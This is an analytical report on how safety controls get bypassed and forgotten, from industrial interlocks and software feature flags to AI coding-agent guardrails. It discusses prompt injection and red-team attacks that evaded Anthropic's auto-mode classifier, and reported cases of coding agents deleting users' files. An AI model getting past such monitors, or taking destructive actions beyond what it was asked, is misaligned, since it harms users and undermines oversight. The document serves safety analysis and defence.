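If an emergency authorisation needs fewer signatures than a planned one, people with a deadline will label more work as an emergency. The City of Cleveland text removes most of this temptation by requiring the coordinator to carry out the same steps after a burst pipe or an equipment failure as for planned work. Where people must act first, as during an upset at a chemical plant, the authorisation can expire at the end of the shift and go to a reviewer the next morning. Managers should also track what share of bypasses are authorised as emergencies. If 40 of a plant's 50 bypasses in a month were emergencies, either the plant is in serious trouble or the planned authorisation process is too slow.

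#### Deferring a symptom

People can also follow a rule exactly and still miss the real fault. On 20 August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair airliner was overheating on the ground, where its heater should have been off. They disconnected the heater, and the minimum equipment list allowed the plane to fly without it because the crew did not expect icing. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, the alarm for that mistake did not sound, and 154 people died.

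The same relay kept the heater off on the ground and supplied the take-off alarm, so a single fault could have caused both problems, though Spanish investigators could not establish this conclusively. The list correctly treated the heater as unnecessary in that weather, but nobody had asked why it was on. Before deferring a repair, staff should know what caused the fault or at least what else shares the same power, wiring or software.

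### Repair, redesign or retire

A team's second request to extend a bypass is a good time to stop treating it as temporary. By then the team has been wrong twice about how long it would need the bypass, so someone outside the team should decide whether to repair, redesign or formally retire the control.

| What the reviewer finds | Decision | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The control is needed and would be acceptable if it worked | Repair | A named person gets a firm date and the parts; work stops or continues under tighter limits until then |
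| The control is needed, but it trips wrongly or blocks a legitimate task | Redesign | Engineers fix the cause, with a tested substitute in the meantime |
| The hazard has gone, or another control covers it | Retire | A hazard analysis supports the removal, and staff delete the control from drawings, procedures and risk calculations |

How often a control acts can help the reviewer choose. AIChE notes that if a safeguard acts more than about once a year, the process design may have a problem, which repairing the safeguard again would not solve. At the alumina plant, for example, engineers might have looked for a way to keep the slurry moving without exceeding the pressure limit.

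Retiring a control needs the most demanding review because no expiry date will prompt anyone to reconsider it. When someone proposes letting aircraft fly without an item, the FAA requires the proposal to cover the next most critical failure, the extra workload for the crew, and whether any emergency procedure needs the item. Factories and hospitals could use the same questions. The FAA also lets airlines manage items with no effect on safety, such as cabin furnishings, in a separate programme, which leaves reviewers more time for the important ones.

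#### Removing the reason to bypass

Under ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, the designer considers why operators might bypass a guard. The designer lists the machine's tasks and operating modes, such as setting up, cleaning and clearing jams, and checks whether the operator can do each job with the guard in service and whether bypassing it would make the job faster, easier or more visible. If bypassing the guard would help, the designer should first try to remove that advantage, for instance by adding a mode in which the machine moves slowly while the operator holds down a button.

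The next step is to make the switch physically harder to defeat. The designer can hide it, fix it with screws that are hard to remove, or use a coded actuator so that a spare will not work in its place. The machine's controls can also check that the guard door opens when it should. If a job requires someone to open the door every hour and the switch registers it as closed all day, an operator has probably defeated the switch.

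This order makes sense for machines like those in the 2006 German survey that had no safe way to do the work with the guard in place. With a better lock, their operators would still have had the same job to do and more reason to break the lock. The German figures can't show the standard's effect, because the surveys from before and after its publication in 2013 are not comparable. A fair test would install the new operating modes on some machines and not on otherwise similar ones, then send inspectors unannounced to count the bypassed guards in both groups.

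## Which software tools stop switches and exceptions from being forgotten?

Most of the rules for aircraft, reactors and buildings rely on a person noticing that a deadline has passed. In software, developers can write the deadline into the switch and have a program check it every day. When the date arrives, the program may send a reminder, block the new version from being built, or reverse the switch. Many of these tools exist to clear clutter out of code, so a tool that works well for an unfinished menu may mishandle a safety check.

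### Chromium's expiring flags

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a page where users can switch experimental features on and off. Nearly every flag on the page has an owner and an expiry milestone, which is the number of a Chrome release. A flag's record looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "new-download-menu",
  "owners": ["alice", "downloads-team@example.com"],
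  "expiry_milestone": 105
}
```

Under the rules in *Chromium Flag Expiry*, by the developers ellyjones and avi, this flag works normally up to release 105. It is expired in releases 106 and 107, but users who still need it can restore it with a temporary override. From release 108, the override no longer works. People who depend on the flag therefore find out that it has expired while they can still restore it. According to ellyjones and avi, the page had about 600 flags, many obsolete, when the project adopted expiry dates.

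When a switch expires, users can no longer use it, but its code remains until a developer deletes it. Developers often do only part of this cleanup. Ambard (2026), in *Cleanup abandoned flags*, proposed deleting leftover records for about 170 expired flags. Ambard's first automatic search had wrongly removed the record of a flag still in use, because the code referred to that flag through a variable instead of by name.

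The dates are also easy to move, as *Chromium Flag Ownership* tells developers. One change, Chromium's *[Messages] Extend flag expiry milestone of running experiments*, postponed several dates at once. Another, Chromium's *LinkPreview*, gave a flag five more releases because its developers were still evaluating the feature. Both extensions may have been sensible, but nobody outside the team had to agree that the experiments needed more time.

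A third extension, Chromium's *[CrOS Cellular] Extend expiry to M89 for updated_cellular_activation_ui*, had a worse reason. It revived an expired flag, whose feature had never launched, so that developers could use it for a different one. Knight Capital reused an old flag in much the same way. The stakes were far lower for a mobile set-up screen, but a new flag would have avoided the risk.

#### The list of flags that never expire

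Developers will always need some flags for debugging. The Chromium team will probably approve a flag with no expiry date only if its owners regularly ask people to change it, have done so for at least six months and do not expect to stop soon. The owners must write down the reason and add the flag to a list, and an automatic test fails if a flag with no expiry date is missing from that list.

Chromium's *flag never expire list* (2019) had 75 names in Chrome 80, released in 2020. A later version of the list has 162, including 64 of the original 75. Four more of the originals seem only to have changed wording.

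The growth does not prove that developers are abusing the list, since Chromium has gained features that need debugging. But the names on the list have no review dates, and the test that catches permanent flags without permission does not catch permissions that no flag uses any more. A list of permanent exceptions to a safety control should give each entry an owner and a review date.

### Kubernetes gates that lock

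Kubernetes calls its feature flags gates. An experimental feature starts with its gate off, and in the next stage the gate is on but administrators can turn it off. Once the feature is stable, developers lock the gate on. Tërnava gives an example, which in simplified form looks like this:

```go
NewFeature: {Default: true, LockToDefault: true}, // locked in 1.33, remove in 1.36
```

The words after the two slashes are a note to other developers and have no effect on how the software runs. If nobody acts on the note, the gate stays in the code after release 1.36. But `LockToDefault: true` takes effect automatically and prevents anyone from switching the feature off, so if the feature were a safety control, the lock would restore it.

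The three-release wait gives people about a year to remove the gate from their settings, as Jefftree explains in *Update feature gate documentation for compatibility version* (2024). Kubernetes also requires retired gates to produce a warning when someone uses them. After developers delete a gate, any setting that still names it causes a hard failure.

Such failures can take down a whole system. StarlingX's *Need to sanitize SCTPSupport feature gate before upgrading to K8s 1.22* (2023) describes an upgrade that left a central Kubernetes component unable to start because the settings still named a deleted gate. The developers changed the upgrade to remove the old name first. In Red Hat's *Update from OpenShift Container Platform 4.10 to 4.11 stuck*, a machine never rejoined its cluster because the settings specified "off" for a gate that the new version had locked on. Kubernetes systems usually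 update only a few machines at a time, which limits the damage. A Red Hat request for improvement asked for a warning before the update begins.

Kubernetes could have avoided these outages by ignoring the outdated settings, but administrators would then have believed that a feature was off when it was on. Rejecting the setting openly is safer, and it is safest to do so before the upgrade, while the old version is still running.

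### GitLab's deadlines and reminders

GitLab sets a maximum life for each type of flag. Flags that reduce the risk of a new release may stay for two months, flags that hide unfinished work for four, and flags for trial features for six. Every flag has a short file:

```yaml
name: my_feature_flag
milestone: '16.9'
group: group::composition analysis
type: beta
default_enabled: false
```

The milestone is the release in which developers added the flag. GitLab publishes a release every month, so this flag reaches its limit in release 17.3. The flag keeps working after that, and the team responsible gets a report with a request to act.

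The reports do not always succeed, and they achieve little once a team has stopped tracking the work. On 1 October 2025, GitLab's *Feature flags requiring attention for group::project management* (2025) listed 18 overdue flags for one team. A few had only just reached their limit, but the oldest was due for removal in release 14.2, about four years earlier. For six of the 18, the report showed either no issue for tracking the flag's rollout or a closed one.

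GitLab also has operational flags, which may stay indefinitely if developers review them every 12 months. They confirm that a flag is still needed by changing its milestone to the latest release. This makes a five-year-old flag look new in its own file, although the version history still has the original date. Anyone copying the system for safety controls should record reviews in a separate field, so that the file shows the exception's age and how many times someone has renewed it.

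A more promising GitLab tool lets developers prepare a flag's removal when they create the flag. They save a patch, a file of edits that deletes the flag and keeps the new feature, and a program called gitlab-housekeeper applies it later. The person who understands the code best therefore does the difficult part before forgetting how it works. Because the patch keeps the feature, somebody still has to check that the feature succeeded.

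Removing a flag can cause trouble even when the feature works. During GitLab upgrades from release 17.11.6 to 18.0.4, users could not retry failed jobs because developers had deleted a flag without ever turning it on by default. For a while, machines on the old and new versions behaved differently. A GitLab proposal would require each flag to be on by default for at least one release before its removal.

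Neither GitLab nor Kubernetes offers a clean test of what deadlines achieve, because there is no matching project without them.

### Suppressions that report when they are no longer needed

A suppression usually has no natural end date, because nobody knows when someone will fix the code underneath. It can instead have an end condition. In the programming language Rust, `allow` silences a warning indefinitely, while `expect` silences it only as long as there is something to silence:

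```rust
#[expect(deprecated, reason = "new signing library arrives in March")]
fn sign(message: &[u8]) -> Signature {
    old_sign(message)
}
```

Here a developer knowingly uses an outdated function, `old_sign`. When someone replaces it, the compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) reports that the expected warning did not occur. This report is only a warning by default, but teams can make it stop the build.

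Several linters, which are tools that check code for likely mistakes, can also report comments that disable a rule without hiding any warning. ESLint does this for JavaScript. Ruff does it for Python and can delete the comments automatically. In the ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues followed, about half of the suppressions no longer hid anything, so a team that turns on such a check for the first time may have a lot to delete.

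Deleting comments on that scale is usually safe because they currently have no effect, and it prevents them from accidentally hiding a future warning. However, some comments may be needed by only one version of the tool. If developers use different versions, one may get a warning when such a comment is removed and another when it is kept.

These tools do not flag a suppression that still hides a real problem. If nobody replaces `old_sign`, the expected warning keeps occurring, so the compiler reports nothing. If someone uses a second outdated function in `sign`, the same suppression hides that warning too. Teams still need to give each postponed repair a date or a named owner, and they should attach each suppression to the smallest possible piece of code.

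### Programs that delete old flags

Uber, the ride-hailing company, built a tool called Piranha to remove flags whose features had either launched fully or failed. Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020), in *Introducing Piranha*, describe how it works. An engineer, or an automatic weekly job, gives Piranha the name of a flag and its final value. Suppose the flag in this code is permanently on:

```java
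if (experiments.isTreated(NEW_CHECKOUT)) {
    showNewCheckout();
} else {
    showOldCheckout();
}
```

Piranha replaces all five lines with `showNewCheckout();` and deletes tests that apply only to the old behaviour. It sends the change to the flag's author, who can accept it, edit it or reply that the flag is still in use. Authors did not always respond, so Uber added a second program to remind them. Some authors had changed teams or left the company.

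By March 2020, Uber had used Piranha to remove about 2,000 flags. Between December 2017 and May 2019, engineers accepted 65 per cent of its changes without editing them.

Piranha follows fixed rules, which work best when programmers all write flags in the same few ways. The delivery company DoorDash found that the rules did not suit its code, where a flag's name, the request for its value and the resulting decision are often in three different files. Some of its flags also hold numbers or text instead of on or off. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes a replacement built on Anthropic's Claude models.

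DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has modified it for 90 days and the code still refers to it, unless it is archived or on an exclusion list. One AI agent looks up the flag's current value in the live system and proposes which value to keep, and an engineer confirms it. Another agent then edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

| Difficulty of the removal | Flags | Accepted first time | Accepted after revision | Failed |
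|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 31 (62%) | 14 (28%) | 5 (10%) |

The share accepted first time is close to Piranha's 65 per cent, but the two figures come from different companies and different kinds of code, so we can't use them to judge which tool is better. In the five failures, the agent deleted most of the old code but missed one or two links in a long chain of files. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 changes, but by the rule of three, up to 6 per cent of such changes could still cause one.

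Each removal cost $4.79 on average and took about 14 minutes. DoorDash estimates that an engineer would need one to two hours. In May 2026 the company had 1,659 stale flags. Clearing them all would cost about $7,900 in AI charges at that price, or take at least 1,659 hours by hand. Even with the AI, engineers would still have to confirm the values and review the changes.

#### When clean-up deletes the safety check

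Automated removal is dangerous for flags that disable safety controls. Suppose engineers use a flag to turn off an upload scanner during an outage and then forget to turn the scanner back on. After 90 days the flag looks stale. Because the scanner is off for everyone in the live system, the proposed clean-up keeps it off and deletes its code, along with the tests that would have failed without it. Accepting that change makes the shutdown permanent and takes the flag off the list of old flags.

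The engineer who confirms the flag's value is the main protection against this mistake. Chandratre and Datar suggest skipping that step in future for low-risk flags, such as those that are fully on and whose live value matches the default in the code. Engineers should always confirm the value of flags that control safety checks. Developers should label these flags when creating them, and when one goes stale, they should consider whether to turn the check back on.

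### Access that ends by itself

People who can disable a control often have administrator rights, and many companies now grant those rights for a few hours at a time. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, for example, an employee who is eligible for a powerful role must activate it for a limited period before using it. The company can require a written reason and a colleague's approval, and the system withdraws the role automatically when the period ends.

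When an administrator's temporary access expires, the changes they made stay in place. Someone with one hour of access can switch off a security log, and the log will still be off when the hour ends. Expiring access limits who can disable a control and when, but restoring the control needs its own timer or a check at the end of the session. A sensible system would list the settings that changed and prompt the administrator to reverse or justify each one.

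Access can also expire halfway through a repair, which is worse than an ordinary delay if it leaves the system neither safe nor working. A warning ten minutes before access expires, with a quick extension that a colleague can see, would deal with most such cases. If people activate the same role every morning, the approvals have become routine, and someone should ask whether the job needs that role.

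Emergencies need a faster route, which engineers call break-glass access, after the pane people break to reach a fire alarm. In a hospital, a doctor might give a reason and then open the record of a patient the system doesn't list as theirs. A company might keep the password for an emergency administrator account in a safe, in case the normal sign-in service fails. Any use of break-glass access should alert someone immediately and leave a log entry for review.

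The review keeps the emergency route from becoming the normal one. A reviewer can ask about two uses a month but not two thousand. Someone also has to change the password of a shared emergency account after each use, or everyone who learned it during the emergency keeps access. The account needs regular testing too, because otherwise people may not discover that it is broken until everything else has failed.

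### Comparing live settings with approved ones

Expiry dates help only with changes that somebody recorded. To find the others, a program can compare the settings a system is using with an approved copy. Engineers call the differences drift. Many companies keep the approved copy in version control, where a colleague usually reviews each change. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems, can list the differences without changing anything. Argo CD, which manages software on Kubernetes, can also reverse them:

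```yaml
syncPolicy:
  automated:
    selfHeal: true
```

With this setting, the comparison tool may turn a check back on within minutes of an engineer turning it off by hand. That is useful if the engineer would have forgotten, but it could restart an outage that the check had caused. Engineers who expect such reversals may disable the tool first, which removes protection from every setting it monitors. They need a way to record a temporary exception for one setting, with an end time after which the tool restores it.

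Comparing a system with its approved copy finds only departures from that copy, so it never flags an exception the copy contains. At Guam, a comparison with the 1996 software would have found no difference, because that software contained the inhibited setting. Comparison would have worked better at Wang Fuk Court, where no notice covered the alarm switches. Reviewers should periodically read the approved exceptions as well as the list of differences.

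### Setting off the alarm on purpose

A control can have the right settings and still not work. The most direct check is a synthetic test, in which a program creates a harmless version of the danger and confirms that the alarm reaches the people who should respond. For example, antivirus makers have long agreed that their products should report the EICAR test file, which is short and harmless, as if it were a virus.

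For monitoring systems, one common method is an alert that never stops. In Prometheus, a popular monitoring tool, it takes two lines:

```yaml
- alert: Watchdog
  expr: vector(1)
```

The second line is a condition that is always true, so a separate service should receive the alert continuously. If the alert stops arriving, that service contacts the staff. Without this check, a failed alarm system would look the same as a day with no problems. The receiving service must not share a power supply or network with the system it monitors.

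The Watchdog alert tests only alert delivery. A detection rule with a bad exclusion can fail to fire while Watchdog still arrives on time, so each important rule needs its own test. The test should also cover the activity that the rule excludes. If a rule ignores the nightly backup program, a tester could copy files in bulk under that program's name and check whether any other rule fires.

Test cases have to be entered the same way as real ones. The thyroid alert at the Boston hospital still worked for patients whose records had the drug's old code, so a test using a permanent fake patient created before the code changed would have kept passing for years. Creating a new test patient each week through the normal ordering screen would have exposed the fault within about a week.

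Frequent testing shortens the time a fault can stay hidden. If a control is equally likely to fail at any moment and the test always detects the failure, a weekly test finds it after three and a half days on average, and a yearly test after six months. But staff may begin to ignore an alarm they hear every week, and an engineer who tires of test alerts may exclude them from the rule. The test would then correctly fail, but staff might not find out if someone had also switched off the message that reports failed tests.

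## Are AI guardrails already being left off?

Many users of AI coding agents have turned off the prompts that ask for their permission, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how many. The evidence about other guardrails is weaker. AI model providers have turned some content filters off by default and relaxed other guardrails for approved customers, but these are mostly policy decisions made openly, not temporary changes that someone forgot to reverse.

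### Permission prompts in Claude Code

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asked for approval before changing a file or running a command. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave the figure as 97 per cent.

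The rise is weak evidence that users became more careless, because Anthropic does not explain which users or dates either figure covers. A high approval rate can also be correct, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of permission requests. They probably read the plans more closely, but people also reject plans because they want the work done another way.

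Figures on how often users switch the prompts off are more useful.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who have ever bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

The 62 per cent includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The 25 per cent is a better guide to how often the guardrail is off, but it does not show how many of those sessions were dangerous, because some users run the agent in an isolated environment, where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced a partial alternative to the prompts in March, warned against skipping permissions outside such environments.

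The allow-rules look most like permanently disabled controls. A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts can write a rule that lets Claude run any Python command. Since a Python script can do almost anything the user can, the rule removes most of the protection, although the prompts still appear for other commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow every command and another 43 per cent have broad rules like the Python one, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. On the second, about 24 per cent of all active users wrote a very broad rule.

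The measured share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It could not keep growing at that rate for a year, because it would reach 100% first. Anthropic does not report how many users later deleted a rule, so there is no survival curve to compare with the one for exclusions in security rules.

Users have a strong reason to bypass permission prompts. In *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison says he finished three side projects in 48 hours with the checks off, one of them while having breakfast. When he told a room of Claude Code users that they should always skip permissions, and then that they should never do so, they cheered only the first piece of advice.

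### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic also tested how well people use the permission prompts when they are on. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

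Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The published totals are enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

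Having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have added very little. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6 per cent instead of the classifier's 89.0.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This is the most direct measurement of a guardrail weakening with use, although it covers hours, not months. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the fall.

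Real users may do better than 13.6 per cent because they have their own files to lose. They may also do worse, because the testers knew they were being watched and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real ones often are not. The exact percentage is therefore not a reliable estimate for ordinary users, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that these differences are unlikely to reverse it.

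Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells access to Claude and an agent that does not stop for approval can work for longer. It published the experiment in the same post that made the classifier the default. Anthropic also reports that teams and companies using the classifier submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review, but this is weak evidence of a benefit, since the busiest teams may have adopted the classifier first.

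### Why not just turn the prompts back on?

Anthropic argues that restoring the prompts would achieve little because people no longer read them. At the testers' rates, switching a session from bypassed checks to manual prompts would stop about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands, while switching it to the classifier would stop 89.

The new arrangement, called auto mode, does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder. The classifier checks most other actions. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect the decision.

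Anthropic published error rates for an early version in March.

| | Safe actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the classifier less annoying but also less safe. In a job with 200 harmless actions, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 17, while the full system would usually block one or none. But the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The figure for the full system is based on only 52 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

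Accepting more misses can still be the safer choice if fewer false blocks keep people from switching the guardrail off. The quick version catches 93.4 per cent of dangerous actions and the full version 83 per cent. If nobody disabled the full version, the quick one would do worse overall as soon as users disabled it for more than

1 − 0.83 / 0.934 = 0.11

or 11 per cent of their work. A quarter of sessions already start with the manual prompts bypassed, so that is quite possible. The smoke alarm trial in King County found the same thing with real devices: the less irritating type was more likely to be working months later.

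#### Objections to the replacement

Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves each action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By August, auto mode was becoming the default for individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps for those customers. There were many more tests in those months, so Anthropic had not simply grown used to the risk. But Anthropic benefits from the change and also decided how much testing was enough.

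Willison objects to relying on AI detection at all. The concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Willison argues that a defence against attackers is not useful unless it works every time, and that the only credible protection is a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested auto mode for Anthropic, got 7 per cent of its synthetic attacks past the improved classifier, down from 12 per cent. If an attacker had the same success rate and could try ten separate users, the chance of getting through at least once would be

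1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52

Anthropic warns that the 7 per cent figure does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Willison's objection is also much weaker for accidents, because an agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" is not searching for a gap in the classifier. Stopping most such mistakes is therefore worthwhile.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is less convincing than the experiment. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But the comparison depends on how often each kind of session was flagged. If auto-mode sessions were flagged three times as often, such harm would be slightly more common in them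 overall (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 6.3).

The change may also miss the people who most need it. Users who had already chosen a different default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Those users presumably include many who start every session with the checks bypassed. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user returns to manual prompts. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may be in the habit of approving everything.

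### Files that agents damaged

The effects of not checking are harder to measure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, covering 13 agent products. ("YOLO", for "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) In 158 of the reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses.

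In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31 reports, a few of which are also among the 80, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40 per cent were at least partly unrecoverable.

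In one case that followed the usual course of a temporary bypass, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Sandboxes also sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and some products then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

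The 80 reports do not show that skipping approval makes damage more likely. They are 28 per cent of the total, hardly more than the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed. Treating the two as comparable gives an odds ratio of only

(80 / 210) ÷ (0.25 / 0.75) = 1.14

The two figures are not really comparable, because the reports cover many products and two earlier years, and some users may not have mentioned that they had turned the prompts off. A ratio close to 1 would still make sense if most people who see the prompts approve everything, because they would have almost as little protection as people who had turned the prompts off.

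Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 public reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work. They conclude that too many uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. That fits Anthropic's figures, but public reports are a poor basis for estimating how often users do this, because people mostly write about spectacular failures.

### Content filters that start switched off

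Companies that build products on someone else's AI model can often adjust its content filters, which block material such as hate speech or sexual content. Google's default filter settings for its Gemini models have loosened over two years.

In July 2024, Google let developers adjust the filters in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but not turn them off. By November 2025, the filters blocked nothing by default on newer stable models, though the default for most other models was still "Block some". The filters are now "Off" by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model, according to Google's *Safety settings*. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's cloud service, lists the same default and says that "Off" returns no metadata, so a developer would have to turn the filter on to learn what it would have caught.

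Google's models still refuse some requests because of their training. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also lists built-in protections that no customer can disable, which cover severe harms including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google says it leaves the other filters off because of "the model's inherent safety."

That makes the adjustable filters closer to a retired control than a forgotten one. Google made the decision openly, and a filter that mostly repeats what the model already does may block too much harmless material to justify keeping it on. But this argument depends on the model's training working well, and the documentation gives no figures for how much harmful material the model now refuses that the filters used to catch. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the filters had become unnecessary or customers just found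 them inconvenient.

Microsoft keeps its main filters on. Its *Configure content filters*, which covers an older version of its AI platform, describes three levels of control.

| What the customer wants | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|
| Block content of medium and high severity | Nothing, as this is the default |
| Block only high severity | Nothing; any customer can choose it |
| Block nothing, or label content without blocking it | Approval from Microsoft |

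The approval requirement means a customer can't turn the filter off alone, but Microsoft mentions no date on which an approval ends. Labelling without blocking helps find false alarms, but it can continue indefinitely, like the reporting modes for email and websites. A customer can also override the usual filter for a single request by naming a different one in that request. Anyone checking only the usual settings would not see the exception.

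A separate Microsoft filter scans documents for hidden malicious instructions. It is off by default, so customers who never open the settings page aren't protected by it. Since nobody disabled it for them, there is no deadline for restoring it.

Filters can also change without any action by the customer. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a Microsoft customer complained that prompts the filter had blocked as high severity were now getting through, although nobody had changed the settings. That could be a silent loss of protection, like the missing thyroid alert in Boston. But one of the customer's examples was a question in Korean about the latest IT news, so Microsoft may have corrected a false alarm.

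### Exemptions for approved customers

False alarms are a particular problem in computer security because defenders need much of the same information as attackers. When OpenAI introduced classifiers to detect suspicious requests, it warned that the classifiers might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Anthropic lets users whose legitimate work has been blocked apply for a "safeguards adjustment" through its *Cyber Use Case* form.

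Both companies attach conditions to these exemptions. Anthropic generally requires users to let it keep records of their activity, which it uses to monitor for misuse. The exemption normally covers only work on the user's own systems, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. OpenAI limits access to approved users and says it does not remove every safeguard. The retained records are a compensating measure if someone examines them.

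OpenAI has also set a date after which some exemptions lapse. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that individual members who had not adopted a stronger sign-in method by 1 September would return to ordinary access, though OpenAI's help page gives the deadline as 1 October. Either deadline is better than an open-ended exemption, because the guardrail comes back if the user does nothing. However, the sign-in requirement tests the account's security without testing whether the person still needs the exemption.

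These programmes show that providers grant exemptions, but they don't show whether exemptions are accumulating. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many are in force, how old they are and how many have ended. Outside researchers have also found gaps in how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally, but a single inspection cannot show whether such gaps are growing.

### Tempe: emergency braking that switched off when the computer drove

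A 2018 crash shows what can happen when a company disables one safeguard because it expects another to do the same job. On 18 March, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking. Both worked when a person was driving, but Uber made them switch off whenever its own computer took over.

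The Los Angeles Times reported the first official explanation, that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons that are more specific. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

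Uber's own system was less capable in an emergency. After detecting an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false and to give the human operator time to take over. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
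| 1.2 | It recognised an imminent collision and began its one-second wait |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator started to steer |

With the automatic braking disabled, Uber relied on the operator to brake. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of the risk as a contributing factor. It also found that disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection.

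Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on and varied Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that the braking would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed.

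When Uber returned to public roads that December, Volvo's braking stayed on during automated driving. Uber had moved its radar to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. These were real technical problems, but the companies solved them within nine months once they had to.

Anthropic is replacing a person's attention with an automatic system, the reverse of what Uber did, so the crash supports Anthropic's doubts about bored human supervisors. The crash is also a warning to anyone replacing a guardrail, because Uber's new system did less in some respects than the one the company had switched off.

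### Is the AI industry normalizing deviance?

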